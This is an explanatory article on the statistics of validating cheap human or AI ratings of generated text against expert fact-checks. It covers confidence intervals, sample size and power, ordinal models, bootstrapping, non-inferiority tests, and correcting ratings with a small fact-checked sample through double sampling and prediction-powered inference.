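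The usual 95% interval for a correlation comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. A correlation can't go above 1, so the uncertainty around a high one is lopsided. Fisher's method stretches the scale to even this out, adds and subtracts a margin of error, and converts the result back:

1. Convert the correlation: z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].
2. Calculate the limits z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of texts.
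3. Convert each limit back: r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1).

For a correlation of 0.60, Fisher's z is 0.693. With 21 texts, the 95% margin is 1.96/√18, or 0.462, so the limits for z are 0.231 and 1.155. These convert back to correlations of 0.23 and 0.82.

| Texts | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 21 | 0.23 to 0.82 |
| 60 | 0.41 to 0.74 |
| 90 | 0.45 to 0.72 |
| 207 | 0.50 to 0.68 |

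Thomson and Reiter's first trial had 21 basketball stories. If someone had collected ratings of those stories and found a correlation of 0.60, 21 stories would have been too few to tell whether the ratings were nearly useless or very good. Even with all 90 stories that the project eventually fact-checked, the confidence interval would be wide. The headline study had 207 articles.

Researchers can also start from the precision they want. This table shows roughly how many texts they need:

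| Margin of error | True correlation 0.30 | True correlation 0.60 | True correlation 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.20 | 80 | 43 | 18 |
| ±0.10 | 320 | 160 | 55 |
| ±0.05 | 1,275 | 630 | 205 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many texts. Weak correlations also take larger samples to estimate with the same precision as strong ones, so a study planned around a strong correlation will be less precise than expected if the correlation turns out to be weak.

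Many papers only test whether the correlation differs from zero, which is much easier to show. With 21 texts, any correlation above 0.43 is statistically significant. With 207 texts, anything above 0.14 is, but ratings that correlate with a fact-check at only 0.14 can't replace it.

*SHOE* (2026), which introduces a measure for computer-vision systems, reports both. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.799 with human ratings of 500 items, with an interval from 0.765 to 0.829. A test against random ratings gave p < 0.001. The interval is far more informative, because a correlation of 0.2 would also have passed the test. (Fisher's formula is slightly too narrow for Spearman's rho. A common correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + ρ²/2), which here widens the interval only to 0.76–0.83.)

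The formula assumes that the texts are independent and that no extreme text dominates the result. Three stories about the same game are not fully independent, because a surprising game can lead every system to make mistakes. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of raters, since it describes what would happen if the same people rated new texts.

### More texts or more ratings per text

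Collecting more ratings is cheap, so it is tempting to have many people rate a few texts. Suppose m raters give k ratings to each of n texts by one system. The variance of the system's average rating is roughly

T/n + R/m + E/(n × k)

where T is the variance between texts, R is the variance in raters' strictness and E is the remaining noise. More ratings per text shrink only the last term. With T = 1, R = 0.5 and E = 1:

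| Texts | Ratings per text | Raters in total | Total ratings | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 0.180 |
| 100 | 3 | 60 | 300 | 0.022 |
| 300 | 1 | 60 | 300 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 30 | 60 | 3,000 | 0.019 |

The last design has ten times as many ratings as the third but is less precise. The first design is by far the worst, because three people's habits affect every rating.

Studies of real ratings mostly support this. Steen and Markert simulated smaller studies by sampling at random from their ratings of news summaries. For the same total number of judgements, designs with one judgement per summary matched the full study's average score for each summarisation system at least as well as designs with several, and usually better.

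Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion with nearly 140,000 error annotations of machine translations. They simulated many small studies and checked how often a repeat would confirm all of the first study's significant differences between systems. At a fixed budget, they recommend rating each translation once and covering twice as many documents, instead of rating each one twice. But their raters were professional translators, and they warn that the balance of noise may differ in other tasks.

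*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) is a partial exception. It simulates comparing two models' scores with human ratings. Adding items helped most when the measure was how often each model came closer to the human ratings. When the measure was the average size of each model's errors, adding ratings per item helped most, and even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters.

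Comparing ratings with fact-checks changes the calculation too, because each new text needs a fact-check as well as a rating. Suppose a fact-check costs US$30, about what Thomson and Reiter paid for three annotators, and a rating costs US$0.50. A single rating has a reliability of 0.30, and the average of a very large crowd would correlate at 0.70 with the fact-check. Here are four ways to spend about US$3,500:

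| Texts | Ratings per text | Expected correlation | 95% interval | Interval after correcting for rater noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.49 to 0.74 | 0.55 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 80 | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.81 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 25 | 220 | 0.70 | 0.41 to 0.86 | 0.42 to 0.86 |

The last column compares all four designs on how well they estimate the large-crowd correlation, treating the reliability as known. One rating per text is now a bad choice, because it saves only US$4.50 on a text that already costs US$30. Going from 10 ratings to 220 is also wasteful, because it makes the ratings of individual texts more precise but leaves budget for only a quarter as many texts. With these costs, anything from about 10 to 30 ratings per text works well.

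Researchers who plan to collect only three ratings per text need to know how well the average of three ratings correlates with expert fact-checking. They can calculate this by drawing three of the ten ratings for each text at random, averaging them, correlating the averages with the expert scores, and repeating the process many times.

### What the guides recommend

Van der Lee and colleagues recommend at least three expert annotators for difficult judgements and two or three for simpler ones. For ordinary readers, they cite a finding that most studies with fewer than 50 participants have too little statistical power, and that most designs need 100 or more. Power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Fewer participants can be enough if each one judges more texts.

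Their other advice covers the form of the study:

- **Scale:** Give the seven points clear verbal labels, or use a ranking task.
- **Questions:** Ask about one quality at a time, because answers about different qualities become more alike when people give them together.
- **Order:** A random order is usually enough. Using every possible order is rarely practical, since even four texts have 24.
- **Attention checks:** Use them with care, because removing everyone who fails can leave an unrepresentative group.
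- **Tests:** Divide the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. With five hypotheses, each needs p < 0.01 instead of p < 0.05.

An expanded version of the guide, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), arranges the recommendations by stage, from planning to release.

The 2019 guide doesn't cover how many texts to use. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) address this with simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. Researchers decide how big an effect they want to detect, generate artificial ratings with realistic differences between raters and texts, and run their planned test on them. They repeat the generation and testing thousands of times. Power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction.

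Card and colleagues applied this to the most common design at a large 2019 conference, which used three workers and 100 items. With the noise typical of their datasets, this design had less than 80% power to detect differences between systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7, a very large difference between two averages.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In one of the paper's examples, 65% of people prefer System B. A sample of 100 people will usually show a significant preference for B, but a sample of 25 has only about a 30% chance of doing so. With 25 people, a result in B's favour is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose B, so every such result exaggerates B's lead.

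*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* includes a power analysis in its checklist for human evaluations, and *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) has fields for the power of the sample and a link to the script used to calculate it. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which tests automatic measures of whether a simplified legal text keeps its meaning, is one of the few papers that report their power. Its power to separate the two best measures was only 0.33, and reporting this lets readers see that the comparison is weak evidence.

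Researchers should calculate power before collecting data. Card and colleagues advise against calculating it from the difference a study found, because that difference may be exaggerated.

### Assigning texts to raters

The analysis plan should state the fact-check score, the main statistic, how much worse than a fact-checker the ratings may be, and who rates what. Steen and Markert used 100 news articles with five summaries each. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five, so each block contained 25 summaries. Three people rated each block, and nobody rated more than one, which made 60 raters and 1,500 judgements for each quality. This design prevents a few fast workers from dominating the results, as can happen on platforms where people may do as many tasks as they like.

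Riley and colleagues recommend giving every rater an equal share of the work and having the same person rate all systems' outputs for the same input. A rater who is strict about a certain topic then lowers every system's scores equally. They also tried adjusting each rater's scores to the same average and spread, but recommend this only weakly because it helped most in badly balanced studies.

Showing a rater several texts about the same game gives them clues about accuracy that they wouldn't get from reading just one, as in normal use. If one story says the Warriors won and another says they lost, the rater learns that at least one is wrong. A study of how well accuracy ratings work in practice should give each rater only one text per game, while still giving everyone a similar mix of systems. Showing raters several texts per game is more useful when the goal is only to rank systems.

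### A model for ordered ratings

Several ratings by one person are not independent, and neither are several ratings of one text. Analysing them as if they were can produce false discoveries. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all systems were equally good, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. A standard test should find a significant difference in 5% of such studies. It did so in about 40% when the same three people judged everything, and still in about 8% when there were 60 raters.

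A cumulative-link mixed model deals with both kinds of dependence and respects the order of the scale. For a comparison with fact-checks, it can take this form:

log odds of a rating above c = b × errors + rater effect + text effect − threshold for c

Each point on the scale except the highest has its own threshold, so the steps don't have to be equal. The rater effect is positive for a lenient rater. The text effect covers anything besides a text's errors that makes raters in general score it higher or lower, such as a confident tone.

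Suppose b is −0.1 and an average rater has a 70% chance of giving a text with five errors a 6 or 7. Ten more errors lower the log odds by 1, which reduces the chance to 46%. A lenient rater with an effect of +1 has a 70% chance of giving that text with 15 errors a 6 or 7.

The model also estimates the correlation between the number of errors and the score that raters have in common, which excludes rater noise. If the number of errors has a standard deviation of 6, errors account for a standard deviation of 0.6 on the model's scale (0.1 × 6). If the text effects have a standard deviation of 0.8, the correlation is 0.6/√(0.6² + 0.8²), or 0.60. More raters would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't raise it, and noise in the fact-check still lowers it.

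Steen and Markert's model also lets raters favour different systems and documents suit some systems better than others. The equivalent here is to let b vary between raters, because some people notice errors that others miss. Such a model needs many raters, since three are too few to estimate how much people in general differ.

### When treating ratings as numbers does harm

Williams (2021) points out in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that psychology students learn S. S. Stevens's rules about which analyses suit which type of scale. Applied strictly, these rules would forbid averaging ratings, because a rating scale gives only an order.

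Averages are misleading when the shape of the rating distribution differs between texts. Suppose four raters give one text 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another 2, 2, 6 and 7. The second text has the higher average, 4.25 against 4. But if the top of the scale is compressed, so that a 6 is worth 5.2 and a 7 is worth 5.4, the second text's average drops to 3.65 and the order reverses. If one text's ratings are higher throughout, from lowest to highest, changing the spacing between scale points cannot reverse the order of the averages.

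Treating ratings as numbers can also waste data. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) simulated comparisons between two systems, using settings from real evaluations of generated text. They analysed each simulated study with a linear mixed model, which treats ratings as numbers, and with an ordinal mixed model. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect a real difference, and was about as likely to detect one with 50 items as the linear model was with 100. Its advantage was largest when differences were small and ratings were noisy.

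This probably overstates the benefit. Howcroft and Rieser generated the artificial ratings from an ordinal model, so that model's assumptions were correct by design. They also ran only 100 simulations per setting, so each power estimate has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

De Winter and Dodou, however, found in 2010 that two simple tests for five-point items, one that uses averages and one that uses only ranks, had similar power. Their comparison didn't include repeated ratings by the same people, so it doesn't directly contradict Howcroft and Rieser.

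Treating ratings as plain numbers is reasonable when correlating fact-checks with averages of ten or more ratings, especially if future users will also work with averages. The ordinal model is better for single ratings, for scales where most answers are 6 or 7, and for small differences between systems. If the two analyses lead to different conclusions, the result depends on the assumed spacing between scale points, and researchers should report that.

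### Bootstrapping over texts and raters

Fisher's interval covers the choice of texts but not the choice of raters. A bootstrap can cover both. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it:

1. Draw as many texts as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw raters in the same way, and keep the ratings that the chosen raters gave to the chosen texts.
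3. Average the ratings for each text and calculate the correlation with the fact-check.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the correlations form the interval.

Researchers should draw related texts as a group. If three systems wrote about each game, that means drawing games rather than single stories. If each rater sees only one block, as in Steen and Markert's design, it means drawing whole blocks. Riley and colleagues follow the same principle in their significance tests by always swapping all of a document's segments at once.

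The method needs a reasonable number of raters. With only three, there are ten possible combinations to draw, and in most of them one person counts two or three times. Drawing a rater more than once also adds noise to the averages, which lowers the correlations a little.

Resampling can't make up for a narrow choice of texts, because it takes many different texts overall to learn how ratings would turn out on new ones. It can help keep each evaluator's task short, though. In *An Empirical Study on the Number of Items in Human Evaluation* by González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2024), resampling helped to produce significant results when each evaluator saw only a few items.

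### Comparing two quick methods

A team may want to know whether ratings are better after a short web search than after reading alone. Testing both methods on the same fact-checked texts is cheaper and much more sensitive than running separate studies, because a text that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other.

Suppose researchers try both methods on the same 100 texts, and the average ratings correlate with the fact-check at 0.60 and 0.70. The separate 95% intervals, 0.46 to 0.71 and 0.58 to 0.79, overlap a lot. A test that treats the results as coming from two unrelated studies gives a p-value of about 0.23 for the difference. But if the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.85 with each other, a paired test gives about 0.015. Researchers can also test the difference with a bootstrap. They resample the texts many times, subtract one correlation from the other in each resample,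 and check whether the interval for the difference includes zero.

For yes-or-no decisions, Card and colleagues describe McNemar's test, which uses only the texts where exactly one method is right. Here are invented results for 200 texts:

| | Search right | Search wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading right | 130 | 12 |
| Reading wrong | 28 | 30 |

Searching gives the correct rating for 158 texts and reading for 142. The test statistic is (28 − 12)²/(28 + 12), or 6.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. An unpaired test on the same totals gives a p-value of about 0.06.

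Each rater should use only one method per text, because a rater who uses both will remember their first answer.

### Showing that ratings are close enough

Researchers who want to replace fact-checkers hope to find little or no difference, but a small study can miss even a large one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the example of a pilot study in which people prefer one chatbot in 56% of 50 comparisons. Confirming a preference of that size would take about 731 judgements. If a study with 500 judgements finds no clear preference, the paper attributes this to having too few judgements and doesn't treat it as evidence that the chatbots are equal.

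The figure of 731 is very uncertain because a result of 56% from 50 comparisons has a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 70%. If the true preference is 53%, the same formula gives more than 2,900 judgements. A pilot is better for testing the instructions than for estimating effect size.

An equivalence test checks whether ratings and expert fact-checking differ by less than a margin, which researchers set in advance as the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. They can claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. (The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at 5%.) A non-inferiority test checks only that the ratings aren't worse by more than the margin. It is usually the right test for replacing a fact-checker, since ratings that do better are also acceptable.

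For example, suppose researchers want to use the ratings to choose which texts to check first. They leave out one fact-checker and use the average of the others as the reference. They decide to accept a correlation with the reference up to 0.15 lower for the ratings than for the left-out fact-checker. The intervals below assume that the ratings and the left-out fact-checker each have a correlation of about 0.6 with the reference, and 0.5 with each other.

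| | 25 texts | 400 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings minus fact-checker | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 95% interval | −0.39 to +0.19 | −0.15 to −0.01 |
| Significantly different from zero? | No | Yes |
| 90% interval | −0.34 to +0.14 | −0.14 to −0.02 |
| Non-inferior with a margin of 0.15? | No | Yes |

The small study finds no significant difference, but the ratings could still be 0.34 worse. The large study shows that the ratings are worse, but by little enough to accept.

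If the ratings are really as good as the fact-checker's, such a test needs about 150 texts for 80% power with a margin of 0.15, and about 340 with a margin of 0.10. If the ratings are really 0.05 worse, it needs nearly 1,400 texts with a margin of 0.10. A team with 50 fact-checked texts can measure roughly how good its ratings are, but it probably can't show that they are as good as a fact-checker's.

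In the headline study, the interval for eight raters implies a one-sided lower limit of about 0.52. With the published benchmark of 0.62 and a margin of 0.05, that lower limit would have to be above 0.57, so the crowd fails. With a margin of 0.10, it would have to be above 0.52, and the published figures are too rounded to show whether it is. With the fairer benchmark of 0.72 and the same 0.10 margin, it would have to be above 0.62, and the crowd falls well short.

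Calibration can be checked by testing whether the average bias lies within acceptable limits in both directions. Suppose ratings converted into error counts average 0.4 errors higher than the experts' counts, and researchers will accept a bias of up to one error either way. If the differences between the two counts have a standard deviation of 5, the 90% interval for the average bias with 100 texts is −0.4 to +1.2, which fails because it extends above +1. With 400 texts, the interval is 0.0 to +0.8, which passes.

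### Current practice

Researchers who evaluate generated text rarely use a power analysis to choose their sample size. Mei and colleagues read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long machine-written texts, and none of the papers did. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or significance tests. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median evaluation had 170 samples and three annotators. About half of the papers with several annotators reported how well the annotators agreed.

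These figures cover all kinds of quality, not only accuracy. They are also generous, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, adequate or not. Their coding had some noise, with a kappa of 0.51 between the coders and the lead authors on yes-or-no questions in five papers.

Papers seem to report agreement more often than they used to. Van der Lee and colleagues found that only 12.5% of the 2018 papers with a human evaluation reported it, compared with 46% of all the papers here. Statistical analysis may have become rarer, since a third of the 2018 papers included some. The two surveys covered different kinds of papers and used different definitions, so neither trend is certain.

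The small number of annotators is a bigger weakness than the usual number of samples. If all 170 samples were different texts with a fact-check, a correlation of 0.60 would have a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.69. But ratings from three annotators are weak evidence of how other people would rate the same texts. Mei and colleagues also found that only 22% of papers described any procedure for ensuring annotation quality, and 23% didn't give the number of annotators.

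### A protocol to follow

This plan suits a team that wants to know whether quick ratings track the accuracy of individual texts from one system. It uses the costs from the earlier example.

1. **Write the plan.** Choose one error score, one main correlation and one margin, and record them publicly before collecting any data.
2. **Run a pilot.** Have a few people rate about 20 texts, and fix any instructions they misunderstand. Don't use the pilot to estimate the correlation.
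3. **Choose the texts.** Draw about 160 at random from the system's normal output, for a margin of error of about ±0.10 if the correlation is near 0.60. Use 340 or more for a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.10.
4. **Fact-check them.** Have three qualified people check every text without seeing the ratings, and keep their separate results. At US$30 per text, 160 texts cost US$4,800.
5. **Collect the ratings.** Get ten ratings per text on a labelled seven-point scale, asking only about accuracy. Eighty raters with 20 texts each would cost US$800. Recruit the same kind of people who will do the job later.
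6. **Balance the work.** Give every rater the same number of texts in random order, with no two texts about the same event.
7. **Calculate the main result.** Correlate average ratings with the error score and bootstrap over texts and raters. Repeat this for the number of ratings per text that the project will really use.
8. **Compare with a fact-checker.** Leave out each fact-checker in turn, and test the difference against the margin from step 1.
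9. **Check the analysis.** Fit the ordinal model, plot ratings against errors, and look for single texts or raters that drive the result.
10. **Publish the data.** Release the anonymised ratings, the separate fact-checks and the code.

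## Correcting cheap ratings with a small fact-checked sample

Ratings that fail a non-inferiority test can still be useful. If a team wants to estimate an average, such as the number of errors a chatbot makes per text, it can collect ratings of every text, fact-check a random subset, and use the subset to correct the ratings. Survey statisticians call this double sampling, or two-phase sampling. It can work even when the ratings are far too lenient, as long as they rise and fall with accuracy.

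### Estimating an average

Suppose a team has ratings for 600 texts from one system and fact-checks a random 60 of them. The ratings average 5.4 across all 600 texts and 5.6 across the 60 fact-checked texts. The fact-checkers find an average of 5.0 errors per text in those 60.

1. **Turn each rating into a predicted number of errors.** Say each point below 7 stands for two errors.
2. **Average the predictions over all the texts.** This gives (7 − 5.4) × 2, or 3.2 errors.
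3. **Find the average gap in the subset.** The average prediction there is 2.8 errors and the fact-checkers found 5.0, so the gap is 2.2.
4. **Add the two.** The estimate is 3.2 + 2.2, or 5.4 errors per text.

The estimate is higher than the 5.0 from the fact-checks alone because the 60 fact-checked texts had slightly better ratings than the rest. The raters' leniency doesn't affect the estimate, because if the rule predicted one more error for every text, the gap would shrink by one and the estimate would stay the same.

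The number of errors per rating point does matter, and the best choice is the slope of a line fitted to the subset. *Chapter 11 Two-phase random sampling*, from a textbook on sampling, splits the variance of the resulting estimate into two parts. If S² is the variance of the error counts, the parts are roughly:

- **S²/N**, because the N rated texts are only a sample of what the system writes.
- **(1 − n/N) × S²(1 − r²)/n**, because the team fact-checked only n of them. The ratings explain a share r² of the variance, where r is their correlation with the fact-check.

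Fact-checks alone have a variance of S²/n. Dividing the sum of the two parts by this gives the relative variance:

1 − r²(1 − n/N)

If the error counts in the example have a standard deviation of 4 and r is 0.6, the 95% interval is 4.6 to 6.2 errors, compared with 4.0 to 6.0 using the fact-checks alone.

### What a correlation is worth

With 60 fact-checks and 600 rated texts, the formula gives:

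| Correlation | Relative variance | Interval narrower by | Fact-checks alone that would be as precise | Fact-checks needed to match 60 without ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 4% | 65 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 18% | 89 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 48% | 221 | 12 |

With a correlation of 0.3, collecting 600 ratings saves the team five fact-checks. Doubling the correlation saves about four times as many, because the saving depends on the correlation squared. At the correlation of −0.39 that Cecil and Freedman found for medical answers, 60 fact-checks combined with ratings would be as informative as about 70 fact-checks alone.

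*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) tests this kind of correction with automatic scores in place of quick human ratings and human judgements in place of fact-checks. Halving the number of human judgements requires a correlation above 0.707 between the two, even with unlimited automatic scores. The automatic scores available at the time correlated much more weakly and saved only 7% to 13% of the human judgements.

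Noise in the expensive judgements also limits how many of them can be avoided. In Chaganty and colleagues' data on whether answers to questions were correct, about half of the variance in single human judgements was noise, so even a perfect automatic score could have cut the number of judgements needed by only about half. The r in the formula is therefore the observed correlation, uncorrected for noise.

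Ratings also cost money. If c is the cost of rating a text divided by the cost of fact-checking it, ratings save money only when r is above 2√c/(1 + c). In the earlier cost example, a fact-check costs US$30 and a rating US$0.50, so the threshold for a single rating is 0.25, and its correlation of 0.38 is high enough. For the average of ten ratings, the threshold is 0.70 and the correlation is only 0.63, so collecting ten ratings costs more than it saves.

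*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the best share of texts to fact-check, which is √(c(1 − r²)/r²) when the predictions come from a fitted line. At the prices above, the best plan is to get two ratings per text and fact-check about a third of the texts. This costs about 7% less than fact-checks alone for the same precision, which is hardly worth the trouble. Ratings from a language model can cost almost nothing, so they may be worth using even if they correlate only weakly with fact-checks.

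*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning the number of fact-checks. According to the paper, treating predictions as gold-standard labels makes the planned sample too small.

### Correcting yes-or-no ratings

Sometimes the question is what share of texts are unacceptable, and raters simply flag a text or accept it. If researchers already know the raters' sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the flagged share with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the two ways a text can get flagged:

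flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose raters flag 170 of 1,000 texts, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The corrected share is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.07/0.70, which is 10%.

The denominator is close to zero when raters miss most of the unacceptable texts, and small mistakes in the inputs then have a huge effect. Suppose 30% of texts are really unacceptable and specificity is really 95%. The table shows the corrected share if researchers get the specificity slightly wrong:

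| Specificity they assume | Raters who catch 80% | Raters who catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 32% | 38% |
| 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 93% | 28% | 19% |
| 90% | 25% | −5% |

Mistakes of this size are likely, because a sample of 60 fact-checked texts would include about 42 acceptable ones. The specificity estimated from those 42 would have a standard error of more than three percentage points.

With those 60 fact-checks and 600 rated texts, the share corrected with the Rogan-Gladen formula has a standard error of roughly 26 percentage points for the weaker raters. Using only the fact-checks gives a standard error of about 6 points. Double sampling, with each flag counted as 1 and each acceptance as 0, also gives about 6, because it puts very little weight on weak ratings. Even for raters who catch 80%, double sampling gives a smaller standard error than the formula does, 4.0 points compared with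 5.5. The formula is therefore mainly useful when good estimates of sensitivity and specificity already exist and nobody can fact-check the new texts.

Corrected figures are sometimes negative in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in a customer-facing system. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the corrected figure was zero or less. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue depended on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected error rates were negative.

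When raters are weak, a majority vote can catch fewer unacceptable texts than a single rater. If each rater independently catches 20% of unacceptable texts, a majority of five catches only 6%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this effect with real labellers. They missed more than half of the rare cases on average, so larger crowds missed more. Flagging a text when any one of the five raters objects would catch 67% of unacceptable texts, but if each rater correctly passes 95% of acceptable texts, the group would pass only 77% of them.

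### From soil samples to language models

The statistician Jerzy Neyman described a form of double sampling in 1938. A typical use is measuring soil carbon. A cheap sensor gives rough readings at many sites, and a laboratory analyses samples from a random subset of those sites.

In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the idea to predictions from any machine-learning system. They acknowledge that their estimate of an average is the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. Their method also gives confidence intervals for other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, without assuming that the predictions are accurate.

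The original method gives the predictions full weight, which can make the estimate less precise. For example, if predicted error counts varied as much as the real ones but correlated with them at only 0.3, an estimate from 60 fact-checks and 600 ratings would have 36% higher variance than one from the fact-checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing the weight from the data. For an average, this amounts to fitting the slope, as in double sampling.

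In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the method to factual accuracy. They estimated how often biographies of 524 computer scientists, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, were consistent with known facts. The cheap ratings came from a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, with up to three copies debating each case. Combining these with 250 reference labels gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone. But the reference labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, by majority vote of five judgements, and not from human fact-checkers. The experiment therefore tested how well a small model's verdicts can supplement a larger model's.

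Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues combined cheap ratings from a language model with human labels for whether a system's answers were correct and supported by the document it cited. For the same budget, this gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

The method can also compare two systems. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested this on machine translations, with automatic scores as the cheap ratings. The number of human judgements saved depends on how well the difference between two systems' scores on the same input tracks the difference in human judgements. One AI judge's 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time without correction, but close to 95% of the time with it. The corrected intervals were still narrower than those from human judgements alone. The study measured translation quality, so the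 saving may differ for factual errors.

### Which texts to fact-check

The correction works only if the fact-checked texts represent the rest. Suppose the team in the first example checks only short texts to save time, and raters overlook 1.0 errors in a short text but 2.2 in an average one. The estimate will then be too low by 1.2 errors per text, and checking more short texts won't help. The same problem affects a European soil survey of about 22,000 sites. The sites were chosen from a larger random sample, but some sites in that sample could not have been chosen and the chances for the others are unknown, so the standard estimates aren't possible.

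Texts don't all need the same chance of being fact-checked, as long as researchers know each text's chance and none is zero. A team could fact-check half of the low-rated texts and a tenth of the others, then count each checked low-rated text twice and each of the other checked texts ten times. Checking only low-rated texts would miss the errors that raters overlooked. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues tried checking answers more often when their model's uncertainty was higher. This helped little on the question-answering data, because the model's uncertainty varied little between answers.

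Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, combine automated labels for every item, ordinary human labels for a random sample, and expert decisions for a random part of that sample. Experts can review disagreements more often, but they must also review some items on which the human labellers agreed. In simulations, adding the ordinary human labels reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only expert decisions and automated labels.

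Raters and AI judges must not see the fact-check results before they rate, because the method's guarantees depend on predictions made independently of the data used for the correction (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). A small fact-checked subset can also make the standard test unreliable. In Gao and colleagues' simulations with extreme values, that test produced too many false positives when there were few human judgements, while a permutation test was more reliable. Error counts often include a few very bad texts, so a fact-checking study could easily have the same problem.

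### When the writing system changes

A correction that works for one system can be wrong for another, because the new system may make errors that are harder to notice. Suppose 20% of System A's texts and 30% of System B's are unacceptable. Raters have a specificity of 95% for both, but they catch 80% of A's unacceptable texts and only 40% of B's, perhaps because B's texts sound more confident. They flag 20% of A's texts and 15.5% of B's. If researchers correct both figures using A's sensitivity of 80%, they get 20% for A and 14% for B, so the worse system appears better.

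Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A correction that used the same calibration for both models ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected comparison.

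A new model version, a new topic or a different group of raters is therefore a reason to fact-check a new random subset. Old results can help with planning because they suggest how strong the correlation will be, but the gap between ratings and fact-checks has to be measured on the new texts.

### Why it can't certify a single text

In the first example, the corrected average is accurate to within about 0.8 errors either way. The fitted line predicts 2.2 errors for a text with the top rating of 7. But with a correlation of 0.6, the margin for a single text is about 6 errors either way, so that text could have anywhere from zero to eight errors. More fact-checks would make the average more precise but would barely narrow the range for a single text.

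Mistakes that cancel out in an average also remain in the ratings of individual texts. The AI judge in the study of film and product recommendations made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. Because these partly cancelled out, its estimate of the overall error rate was off by only 4 percentage points. An editor who needs to know whether a particular text is accurate still has to have it fact-checked.
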